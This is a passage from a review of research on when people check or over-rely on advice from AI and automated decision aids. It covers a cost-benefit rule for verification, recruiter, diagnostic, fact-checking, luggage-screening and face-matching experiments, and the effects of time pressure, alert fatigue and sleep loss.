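If some people simply liked to delegate, they should do it consistently and in more than one kind of task. Gilbert and colleagues report that a person's tendency to over-use reminders is stable over time. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* also tested whether this tendency carries over to other tasks, by giving the same people two tasks on two consecutive days. One was the reminder task, and in the other they copied a pattern and could either memorise it or keep looking back at the original. People behaved consistently from one day to the next within each task, but those who offloaded more in one task did not offload more in the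 other, even though both relied on short-term memory.

The stability within a task could be partly habit. In another experiment that Gilbert and colleagues review, some people first had to use reminders and others had to use memory. When both groups could later choose freely, they tended to continue with what they had been doing. *Worse Than Human?* similarly found that consumers tended to stay with whichever decision-maker was the default. A worker who always starts with the chatbot may therefore be following a routine that an employer or a software maker set up.

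Simple choices between people and machines don't show much sign of a general preference either. *In Praise of Computation*, a 2025 study, found that people divided about equally when asked to choose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not change their minds. Those who moved seem to have been responding to expected quality. The others might have a fixed preference, or might not have found the information convincing.

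On this evidence, people's reliance on tools is more likely to come from a mixture of effort avoidance, habit and trust in the particular tool than from a general wish to hand over judgement. Blame probably also plays a part in some professions. But most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours, and used tasks people had no reason to care about afterwards. A better test would follow the same workers across several real tasks for months, and compare their choices when the tool was equally accurate and easy to use in each.

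## When is it worth checking a tool's advice?

Skipping a check to save effort is a mistake only if the check was worth the effort. Comparing the expected losses with and without a check roughly applies Moray's proposed standard for judging complacency to a single decision.

### A rule for a single check

Suppose a tool has given an answer and a person must decide whether to verify it. Five quantities matter:

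- p, the chance that the advice is wrong
- d, the chance that a check finds and corrects the error, if there is one
- L, the loss from a wrong answer
- f, the chance that a check turns a right answer into a wrong one
- c, the verification cost, meaning the time, effort and forgone work that the check takes

Someone who follows the advice unchecked loses pL on average. Someone who checks still misses some of the tool's errors, which costs p(1 − d)L, and spoils some of its right answers, which costs (1 − p)fL. They also pay c, whatever they find. The difference between the two totals is:

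gain from checking = pdL − (1 − p)fL − c

Checking is worth it if this value is positive. The table shows three cases with made-up numbers. In each, a wrong answer costs 1,000 dollars, and a check takes 15 dollars' worth of time and corrects 60 percent of errors.

| Chance that the advice is wrong (p) | Chance of spoiling a right answer (f) | Saved by corrections | Lost on spoiled answers | Cost of the check | Gain |
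|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 30 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 5% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 15 | −4 |
| 2% | 0% | 12 | 0 | 15 | −3 |

If checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one, the break-even error rate is c/(dL), which here is 15/600, or 2.5 percent. Below that rate, always checking this tool wastes time. If checking turns 2 percent of right answers into wrong ones, the break-even rate rises to about 5.6 percent.

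False overrides, in which a person replaces the tool's right answer with a wrong one, matter more as tools improve, because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer errors to catch. Even if checking took no time or effort, it would help only when pd is greater than (1 − p)f, where p is the tool's error rate, d is the share of errors that checking corrects, and f is the share of right answers that it spoils. If a tool is wrong 5 percent of the time and checking corrects 60 percent of its errors, a person can spoil at most about 3 percent of the right answers before checking does net harm. If the tool is wrong 1 percent of the time, the limit is about 0.6 percent.

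Some checks almost never turn a right answer into a wrong one. A lawyer who looks up a cited case will nearly always discover if it is invented, and will rarely delete a real one by mistake. In *Flycatcher*, three hours of looking up cases at, say, $400 an hour would have cost the lawyer $1,200, while the court ordered him to pay almost $39,000. Checking was therefore worthwhile if the chance of such an order was above about 3 percent, even ignoring what his client lost.

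The rule also applies to Skitka's students. Their gauges were always right, so given how often the students believed their monitor was wrong, checking the gauges was worthwhile unless they lost more by checking than about 18 percent of what they would lose by a wrong response.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats p as known, but people learn how often a tool is wrong partly by checking it. A tool with a 2.5 percent error rate has about an 8 percent chance of getting 100 answers right in a row, so a long clean record doesn't prove that checking is a waste. Early checks are therefore worth more than the formula suggests. Checking may also keep people in practice, which would matter if the colonoscopy doctors in Poland did lose some skill.

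A check can be worth less than it seems because people may find the same cases hard as the tool does, as the Madrid doctors did. The relevant d is therefore the chance of catching the errors that this particular tool makes. On the other hand, a tool may repeat one mistake for thousands of users, so a single check that exposes it could prevent many losses.

Rare disasters are easy to leave out of L. Suppose that in the example one error in a thousand costs $1 million instead of $1,000. The average loss from an error then roughly doubles, and checking the tool that is wrong 2 percent of the time gains $9 instead of losing $3. But that tool causes such a disaster only once in 50,000 answers, so most of its users would never see one and might reasonably conclude that checking wasn't worthwhile. An average is also a poor guide when a single error would bankrupt a firm or kill a patient.

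L and c also depend on the situation. The person deciding whether to check may bear little of the loss, and a tight deadline makes every minute spent checking harder to spare.

### Can a better tool lead to worse decisions?

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, built a mathematical model in which improving a tool can make the final decisions worse, because people put in less effort. In the model, a recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good. A tool provides a score s between 0 and 1, which tends to be high for good candidates and low for bad ones. The tool's precision, a, runs from 1, where the score is uninformative, up towards infinity, where it is perfect. If half of all candidates are good, the chance that a candidate with score s is good is:

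s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1))

The recruiter can follow the score or spend effort C to find out the truth for certain. A correct decision is worth 1, so the effort is worthwhile only if the chance of error from following the score is greater than C.

Suppose that C is 0.1 and a candidate scores 0.8. With a precision of 2, the candidate has an 80 percent chance of being good. Following the score would carry a 20 percent risk of error, so the recruiter investigates and gets the answer right. With a precision of 3, the same score means a 94 percent chance of being good. The risk of error is 6 percent, so he follows the tool, and his accuracy on such candidates falls from 100 to 94 percent. The recruiter makes perfect decisions with a useless tool, because he always investigates, and with a perfect tool, because he never needs to, but he makes some errors with any tool in between.

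This is the checking rule with L and d set to 1 and f set to 0. The recruiter who stops investigating loses 6 points of accuracy but saves effort worth 10, so stopping is not complacency. By his own reckoning, a more precise tool never leaves him worse off. An employer who cares only about accuracy could still prefer the less precise tool.

The result also relies on the assumption that effort always reveals the truth. Dell’Acqua notes that this rules out cases in which a person gives too little weight to advice from a tool that is more accurate than they are. This happened in his own experiment.

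### The experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelancing website at their usual hourly rates, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew which candidates were above the required level.

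He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups of about 45. One group had no AI, and the others had tools that were right about 75 percent, about 85 percent or practically all of the time. He told recruiters how accurate their tool was and gave them feedback on the first 12 applications, eight of which came with the tool's advice. The results below cover the other 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The times and accuracies for the groups with AI are his estimated effects added to the average for the group without it.

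| Tool | Advice followed | Seconds per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| "Bad AI", 75% accurate | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| "Good AI", 85% accurate | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| Perfect prediction | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the bad AI spent much longer on each application than anyone else, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Recruiters with the good AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the worse tool seems to have slowed people down, rather than the better one making them less attentive. Recruiters with the bad AI didn't open significantly more sections of each application, so they may have spent the extra time thinking about the same evidence.

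The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Recruiters with the bad AI were right only one percentage point more often than those with the good AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that took account of the recruiters' confidence, and those with the bad AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a borderline result (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). Recruiters with high-quality AI were slightly more accurate than those with no AI, though that difference could also be due to chance. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* wrongly says that they decided worse.

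### Did the recruiters improve on the AI?

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, raised a more basic objection. The good AI was right about 85 percent of the time, while the recruiters who used it were right about 74 percent. Accepting every recommendation would have raised their accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. He concluded that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to make them pay attention.

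The paper's figures support Dell'Acqua's claim about the good AI, but not his claim that recruiters with the bad AI could have reached 85 percent by doing nothing. That tool would have scored 75 percent, which is about what they achieved. Even recruiters with the perfect tool made false overrides, rejecting its correct advice 15 percent of the time, although Dell'Acqua had told them that it was right in more than 99 percent of cases.

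We can estimate how often recruiters wrongly overruled the good AI from how often they followed it and how often they were right. The figures suggest that they overruled about half of its wrong recommendations and a fifth of its right ones. In every 100 applications, they corrected about 8 errors and introduced about 18. Such checks would lower accuracy even if they took no time. The estimate is rough, however, and the same calculation for the bad AI implies that recruiters caught about 95 percent of its mistakes, which is hard to believe when they got more than a quarter of the applications wrong without help.

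Experience made recruiters more likely to override correct advice. The perfect AI raised accuracy by about 17 points among less experienced recruiters and by about 11 among more experienced ones, so the experienced group ended up slightly less accurate despite starting ahead. With the bad AI, experienced recruiters seem to have gained more than the others. Their independence helped when the tool was bad but reduced their accuracy when it was excellent, as happened with the professional forecasters who ignored good algorithmic advice.

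Collins also doubts that the difference between the good and bad AI would replicate. The instructions varied in more than the stated accuracy. For example, they described the good AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the bad AI as performing "well" and making "some". It's therefore hard to say why the recruiters behaved differently, but this doesn't affect his main point, which only requires comparing the recruiters with their own tool.

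His recommendation to remove people is harder to apply outside the experiment. He knew the right answers, so he could say the AI was 85 percent accurate. A firm usually can't measure how good its rejected candidates would have been. Real recruiters may also know things about a job that the software doesn't. The experiment scored only mathematical ability, so its recruiters had no chance to use such knowledge. Applicants can also tailor a résumé to get past an algorithm.

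### People who do worse than their tool

Goh, Gallo and colleagues found a similar gap in medicine in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). In late 2023, they gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

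Physicians' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the cases directly, its median was 92 percent. After adjustment, GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The confidence interval is wide, from 2 to 30 points, because the model answered only six cases, three times each.

GPT-4 may often have given the physicians worse answers than it gave the researchers, because the physicians wrote their own prompts while the researchers had carefully refined theirs. The scoring also gave credit for listing the relevant findings, which a language model can do thoroughly in seconds. The result therefore doesn't show that physicians saw the right answer and rejected it. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 did somewhat better than those without it, but the difference could have been due to chance.

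Other trials have found larger benefits. The Madrid doctors included the right diagnosis more often with their assistant than without. According to *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, McDuff and colleagues also found that physicians diagnosed more accurately with a language model than with ordinary searches.

These trials compare people who have a tool with people who don't, which shows whether the tool is worth having. To find out whether checking its advice is worthwhile, we need to compare people who have the tool with the tool alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that allowed both comparisons. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the person or the AI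 was better alone.

The average covers two kinds of experiment with very different results. People and AI together scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone when the AI was better than people, and 0.46 above people alone when people were better. One team ran both kinds of experiment with the same set-up. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 69 percent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 90 percent.

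Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the checking rule, they would have a high d and a low f. This fits the bird result, but the pooled experiments also differ in many other ways. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combinations, because it always sets them against whichever of the person or the AI did better in that experiment, which is partly luck. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, show no overall effect.

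A newer analysis of generative AI nevertheless found a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in these, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. This gap falls to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The agents may have misread some papers, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage.

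Combinations of people and AI did relatively better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people could take only the cases where they are likely to help, instead of checking every answer.

### Too little effort or too much confidence?

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested this idea with online volunteers who judged whether factual statements were true. GPT-4o estimated the chance that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted the estimates so that, for example, about 70 percent of the statements rated 70 percent likely were true. Volunteers could search the web and earned more for accurate answers.

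In the first stage, 1,501 volunteers saw the AI's estimate for every statement. They were right 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent for the AI alone, but there is an important difference when the results are split by the AI's confidence. The table compares the volunteers' estimated accuracy at three confidence levels with the score they would have got by following the AI.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the AI | Volunteers' accuracy |
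|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

The volunteers were more accurate than the AI when it was unsure and less accurate when it was confident. The researchers calculated that the best policy would be to accept the AI's answer automatically when its estimate was below 33 or above 69 percent, and give the remaining statements to people. In a second stage with 2,000 other volunteers, this policy raised accuracy to 74.9 percent, compared with 72.3 percent when people saw the AI's estimate and decided every case themselves. Showing people the estimate for the uncertain statements added almost nothing, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and the AI.

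People may have done worse than a confident AI because they made less effort or because they trusted their own judgement too much. In the checking rule, less effort means a lower d and overconfidence means a higher f. Agarwal and colleagues tried to measure the two separately.

They found that volunteers spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when its estimate was completely uncertain. But the quality of the information volunteers found for themselves barely changed overall. Seeing the AI's estimates lowered the chance that this information pointed to the right answer by only about 0.1 percentage points, though the drop was nearly 3 points for statements the AI rated as probably false.

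Volunteers' overconfidence in their own information reduced their accuracy more than their neglect of the AI's information did. When they said that a statement was definitely false, it was true 29 percent of the time. The researchers estimated that weighing the evidence perfectly would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting the overconfidence would have accounted for 1.7 of those points, while correcting the neglect would have added only 0.1. This breakdown depends on assumptions about how people form beliefs, and the researchers had not planned it in advance.

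Professionals may err differently. In a 2023 study, Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident in their own readings. Underrating the AI and overrating one's own judgement can both lead people to override correct advice, but they call for different remedies. Telling people that the AI is accurate does little for those who already believe it but overrate their own judgement.

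The results are also evidence against making tools deliberately vaguer or less accurate to keep people alert, which Dell'Acqua's model suggests might help. In the fact-checking task, more precise estimates improved people's decisions even though they reduced people's effort. In a task where people respond more strongly to the tool, more precise estimates could still make decisions worse.

Agarwal and colleagues used the volunteers' behaviour to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model with web access that was right on 86.4 percent of a sample of the statements. If people saw its estimates and decided every case, accuracy would fall to about 83 percent. Under the best policy, people would still handle 14 percent of the statements, but overall accuracy would be only 0.3 percentage points higher than if the model decided everything. These forecasts assume that people would treat the model's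 estimates as the 2024 volunteers treated GPT-4o's. The researchers also examined 20 of the model's apparent mistakes and found that in 12 the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous.

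## Do workload and time pressure make people check less?

By the checking rule, people should check less when they have more to do. In the earlier example, a check saved 30 dollars on average and took 15 dollars' worth of time. If a growing queue makes each minute three times as valuable, the same check takes 45 dollars' worth of time and is no longer worth doing. Someone who skips the check in that situation isn't being complacent, even though the tool makes as many errors as before.

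Work pressure can come from competing tasks, which draw attention away from the tool, or from a deadline, which limits the time for each decision. It can also come from the check itself, which may be hard even without other tasks or a deadline because the evidence is scattered or difficult to interpret. Researchers have recently tested deadlines more than the other two.

### Screening luggage against the clock

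In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* (2020), Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey asked people to screen X-ray images of luggage, with 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each one. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable automated aid, and some had a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image. In the second, they inspected the image first, then saw the advice and made a final decision.

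The shorter time limit made performance worse both with and without an aid when the advice came first, but only without an aid when the advice came afterwards.

A likely reason is that people who have already judged an image know how sure they are. If 4.5 seconds was too short to search a crowded bag, they can rely on the aid for that bag and on their own judgement for the next. Advice that comes first can affect the search, because someone who expects a bag to be safe may look less carefully. But Rieger and Manzey tested the two orders in separate experiments, so another difference between the experiments may have contributed.

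Two experiments measured how much of each image people looked at. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices uncover parts of each image with a mouse, within either 5 or 10 seconds. On bags without a weapon, people with the shorter limit uncovered less of the image. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, found that people searching simulated medical images also looked at less of each image when they were under time pressure and when they had an automated aid.

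These results measure checking directly, but they don't show that anyone decided to check less, because people with half the time can't search as much even if they want to. The 2021 results may also leave out the most extreme cases, because the researchers excluded three people from the 5-second group for either giving no response or uncovering nothing before deciding.

### Why people did worse than their aid

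In the 2020 luggage experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) shows how this can happen. In the experiment, 129 people viewed 78 pairs of photographs, each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, and judged whether both photographs were of the same person. They gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system would be right 92.3 percent of the time.

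The first column of results below is calculated from the averages that Hua and colleagues reported.

| Viewing time | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The advice helped most when people had seen the faces for only two seconds, but at every time limit they would have done much better by always accepting it. On average, people gave the wrong final answer on about 16 pairs. The system was wrong on six, so at least ten of those mistakes were on pairs it had judged correctly.

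People seem to have relied too much on their own confidence. When the system was right, they switched to its answer 30 percent of the time if they had been guessing, but only 7 percent of the time if they had felt certain. The rates were almost the same when the system was wrong. Even their "definitely" answers had been right only 74 percent of the time, so deferring to the system would have been better even then. This resembles the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which overconfidence did more damage than neglect of the AI.

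People in the face-matching experiment changed more answers after a shorter look, and the paper's title says that time pressure increases reliance. But their first answers were also worse after a shorter look, so the system disagreed with them more often. When the system was wrong, people's accuracy fell by 44 percent of its starting value at 2 seconds, 45 percent at 5 and 31 percent at 10. Hua and colleagues could not rule out chance as the reason for the difference between time limits, because the system made only two errors at each. People also could not check the advice against the photographs, which were gone by the time it appeared, so the experiment measured how they weighed advice rather than whether they looked for evidence.

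A deadline might help people who tend to ignore a good aid by making them rely on it more. In a simulated drone task described in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people depended more on an aid when they were short of time, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* cites similar findings from earlier work by Rice and Keller. In that work, people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while people under time pressure followed it and did at least as well as the aid alone. The luggage experiments found no such benefit.

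A deadline can also worsen performance by leaving too little time to catch the aid's mistakes. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had people assign uninhabited vehicles to missions with automated advice. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) report that people caught fewer of the aid's errors with 12 seconds to decide than with 25.

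Salatino and colleagues ran an experiment with 36 military cadets and officers, who had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch simulated drone strikes. Participants felt slightly less responsible under the shorter limit, with an average rating of 71 instead of 73 on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers suggest this fits with over-reliance, but they reported no effect of time pressure on the decisions and did not separate correct advice from incorrect advice.

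### Pathologists with a countdown

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues tested a deadline on people doing a task from their own profession. The 28 experts estimated half of the images with a ten-second countdown on the screen. Wrong AI predictions overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7 percent in both conditions. (An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25 percent tumour cells, a threshold for DNA sequencing.)

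In those 19 cases, however, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. They may be right, but the errors varied so much within each small group that chance could easily explain the difference.

There is better evidence that the experts moved further towards the AI's predictions. Their average weight on the advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a rise unlikely to be chance (p = 0.017). But the researchers' formula ignores direction, so any change from the first estimate raises the score. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, which could explain some of the rise without any extra trust in the AI. In a regression, the AI's influence rose by a similar amount, from 0.41 to 0.48, but noisier first estimates could inflate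 that figure too.

Giving the AI more weight under a deadline may also be sensible. With a countdown, the experts' average error rose from 13.6 points to 15.3 without AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. The AI seems to have made up for some of the lost accuracy, and people should usually give more weight to someone else's estimates when their own become less accurate. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists are normally rushed by having many cases, not by a countdown on each image, so they may behave differently at work.

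### Does it matter when the advice arrives?

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested the order of advice within a single experiment. Online volunteers solved logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a list of rules to its symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20 percent, and a wrong one 20 percent. The screen showed all the evidence volunteers needed to check its advice.

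In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half had a timer with a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, which they could exceed. Over-reliance in the table is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed. The score gives one point for the best medicine and half a point for the second-best. The arrows show the change from no timer to a timer.

| Condition | Over-reliance | Seconds per puzzle | Average score |
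|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 |
| Advice first | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 |
| Advice after own answer | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 |

The timer clearly increased over-reliance when people saw the advice first. The increase was smaller and less certain when they had to give their own answer before seeing the advice. Some of what counts as over-reliance here is reasonable, since a person in a hurry may accept a second-best medicine that works.

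The timer hardly reduced the scores of people with AI, while people without AI did much worse. People who saw the advice first could get through about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with the timer, compared with about 16 without it. On these averages, they would have earned around 22 points instead of 12. If the aim was to treat as many aliens as possible, checking less was the right response to the deadline. But they would also have lost about twice as many points through mistakes, so a hospital where a wrong medicine could kill someone might prefer the slower pace.

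People with AI also scored higher on average than the 0.70 the AI would have scored alone. This shows that people don't always make a tool's results worse, as they did in the luggage and face-matching studies. The puzzle solvers could work out the right answer from the rules in front of them, whereas people who had seen two faces for a few seconds had little information to judge by. But the people who over-relied most did not clearly do better than the AI.

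An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues with 159 people found no clear increase in over-reliance under time pressure. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, and once they had worked with the timer, they kept working fast without it. If this also happens at work, people could carry habits from busy periods into quiet ones, and comparing their busy and quiet hours would underestimate the effect of pressure.

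Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on AI advice. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, described by Swaroop and colleagues, people made a first judgement, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their minds. Giving them less time for the first judgement did not consistently increase their reliance on the AI, and giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced it.

One explanation that fits both results is that people who run out of time keep whichever answer they already have. That is often the tool's answer if the advice came first, and their own if they had committed to one beforehand. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, by Mcguire and Bernkopf, adds some support, because people in its experiment took longer to reject an AI partner's advice than to follow it. A shorter deadline would therefore leave less time to reject the advice.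 But nobody has tested the explanation directly across these tasks.

### When the check itself is hard

Many early experiments gave people several things to do at once, so competing tasks became the usual explanation for automation bias. The 1993 experiments on monitoring gauges support this explanation, because people missed the automation's failures only when they had other work. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that doesn't fit it. The researchers expected interruptions and more complex tasks to increase automation bias, but neither had an effect. The interruptions may have been too mild, or interruptions may matter less to someone who can return to a prescription than to someone who has ten seconds to notice a stray gauge pointer.

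Automation bias also occurs when people have only one task. According to Rosbach and colleagues, this led David Lyell and Enrico Coiera to study how complex it is to verify an automated aid's output. A simple check might require one glance at a gauge, while a complex one might require someone to find several pieces of evidence, remember them and work out whether they fit together.

Under the checking rule, the complexity of a check could matter as much as a heavy workload. A queue raises the verification cost by making each minute more valuable. A complex check takes more minutes and is also more likely to miss the error. If the check in the earlier example took twice as long and caught half as many errors, it would cost 30 dollars and save only 15. It wouldn't be worth doing even on a quiet day, so hiring more staff to shorten the queue wouldn't make it worthwhile.

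Consistent with this idea, the Berlin operators skipped more steps on the harder checks, and the online workers missed most of the greenhouse gas errors that were hard to verify.

However, problems that are hard to check are often also hard to solve, as the eardrum photographs were. To separate the two, researchers would need to vary how much work a check takes while keeping the decision equally difficult. The Berlin experiment comes fairly close, since its operators knew how to interpret the readings, but they skipped only a small share of the steps.

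### Alert fatigue

Clinicians also fail to act on correct warnings. Prescribing software may warn a doctor that two drugs interact, or remind her that a patient is due for a vaccine. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites research showing that clinicians dismiss between 49 and 96 percent of such alerts, which is usually called "alert fatigue". Dismissing a correct warning is a form of under-reliance, the opposite of following a tool's mistakes. But if the clinician dismisses it without reading it, she has failed to check, just as she would by accepting advice unread.

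Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. Clinicians might be overloaded, or they might gradually stop responding to an alert as it becomes familiar. The study used records from 2010 to 2013 for 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, covering nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and more than 300,000 drug alerts. For a typical clinician, about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats for the same patient in the same year.

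Clinicians were about 30 percent less likely to accept reminders for each additional reminder they received per visit. Their acceptance rate also fell by about 10 percent for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. A clinician who would otherwise accept 20 percent of reminders would accept 14 percent with one more reminder per visit, or 18 percent with a five-point increase in repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no clear difference.

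Acceptance also didn't fall in the months after six new reminders were introduced, which counts against the idea that alerts simply lose their novelty. But in an earlier study cited by Ancker and colleagues, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. Familiarity may therefore matter for some alerts, but repeated alerts about the same patient seem to be a separate problem.

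The result on workload is weaker than it looks, because visits per year don't measure how rushed a clinician was. A part-time doctor with 600 visits a year could have an afternoon as busy as that of a full-time colleague with 2,000. The results on repetition are also correlations between clinicians. In one of them, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which is hard to explain by simple overload.

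Dismissing a repeated alert may also be good judgement, since the clinician may have considered it at the last visit and found that it didn't apply. Ancker and colleagues did not measure whether each alert was right, so they could not count the mistaken dismissals. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of drug alerts, so either most of these alerts were not worth acting on or clinicians were ignoring many that were.

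The timing of an alert can matter too. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a study based on clinicians' own accounts, one participant described dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". Some participants said they felt less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them altogether.

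Heavy workloads often come with many alerts, so their effects are hard to separate. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes research in UK hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported being less vigilant and dismissing more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. But shifts with many alerts probably also have many sick patients.

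The word "fatigue" is misleading because none of these explanations requires anyone to be tired. A well-rested doctor might still dismiss the fourth copy of the same reminder.

### Which kinds of pressure reduce checking?

Competing tasks can clearly reduce checking when people have to keep watching for something, but the prescribing experiment suggests that they don't do so in every task. Short deadlines reduce how much people look at, partly because they leave no time for more. They increased the acceptance of bad advice in some experiments, made no clear difference to errors in others, and may have made the pathologists' errors larger without making them more frequent. Complex checks could plausibly cause missed errors even without a deadline, but researchers have tested this less directly.

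These findings mostly concern people who are hurried for a short time. The face-matching task took about 22 minutes on average and the alien puzzles about 37, including the instructions, so neither can show how people check at the end of a long shift.

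## Does fatigue make people check less?

At the end of a long shift, people may be short of sleep, at the low point of the body's daily rhythm, dulled by hours of watching a screen, or worn out by making decisions. These states feel alike but have different causes. Someone who slept well can still be at a low point at five in the morning, and a well-rested nurse can be worn out by making decisions by mid-afternoon. On a night shift these states usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake.

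There are two opposite predictions about what tired people do with a decision aid. One is that they check it less, because thinking is harder when they are tired and accepting the aid's answer saves effort. The checking rule also implies less checking, even for someone who isn't trying to save effort, because tiredness can make a check slower, less likely to catch an error and perhaps more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, while the aid works equally well at any hour.

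The other prediction is that tired people check more, because they know they are prone to slips and want to protect the task that matters most. It draws on the psychologist Robert Hockey's 1997 compensatory control model, in which people under stress or fatigue try harder to keep up their performance on the most important task and neglect less important ones. Under this model, checking could belong to either group. Operators would keep doing it if they saw it as part of the diagnosis, and drop it if they saw it as optional. In 1998, Hockey and colleagues found that people who had missed a night's sleep could still manage faults in a simulated plant but used less demanding ways of gathering information, which gave some support to the first prediction.

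### Operators after a night without sleep

In 2011, the Berlin group that ran the AFIRA experiments published the most direct test of the two predictions. Thirty-two engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system twice, a week apart. One session ran from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., and the other from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Half the students had the night session first. In each session they diagnosed faults by hand for 40 minutes, worked with AFIRA for two hours, and then worked by hand again. Half the students used a version of AFIRA that only diagnosed faults, and the other half used one that also carried out the repair.

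AFIRA was right every time until the end of its last block in the second session, when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Half the students encountered this error during the day and half at night.

| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, from 1 (wide awake) to 7 (almost asleep) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Seconds before sending a repair order | 19.6 | 22.7 |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

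Sleepy students checked more and followed the wrong diagnosis less often, whichever version of AFIRA they had. The seven daytime students who followed the wrong diagnosis opened an average of 61.5 percent of the readings they needed for that fault, while the other nine daytime students opened all of them. The seven had also checked less and less as the session went on, whereas checking stayed high throughout the night sessions.

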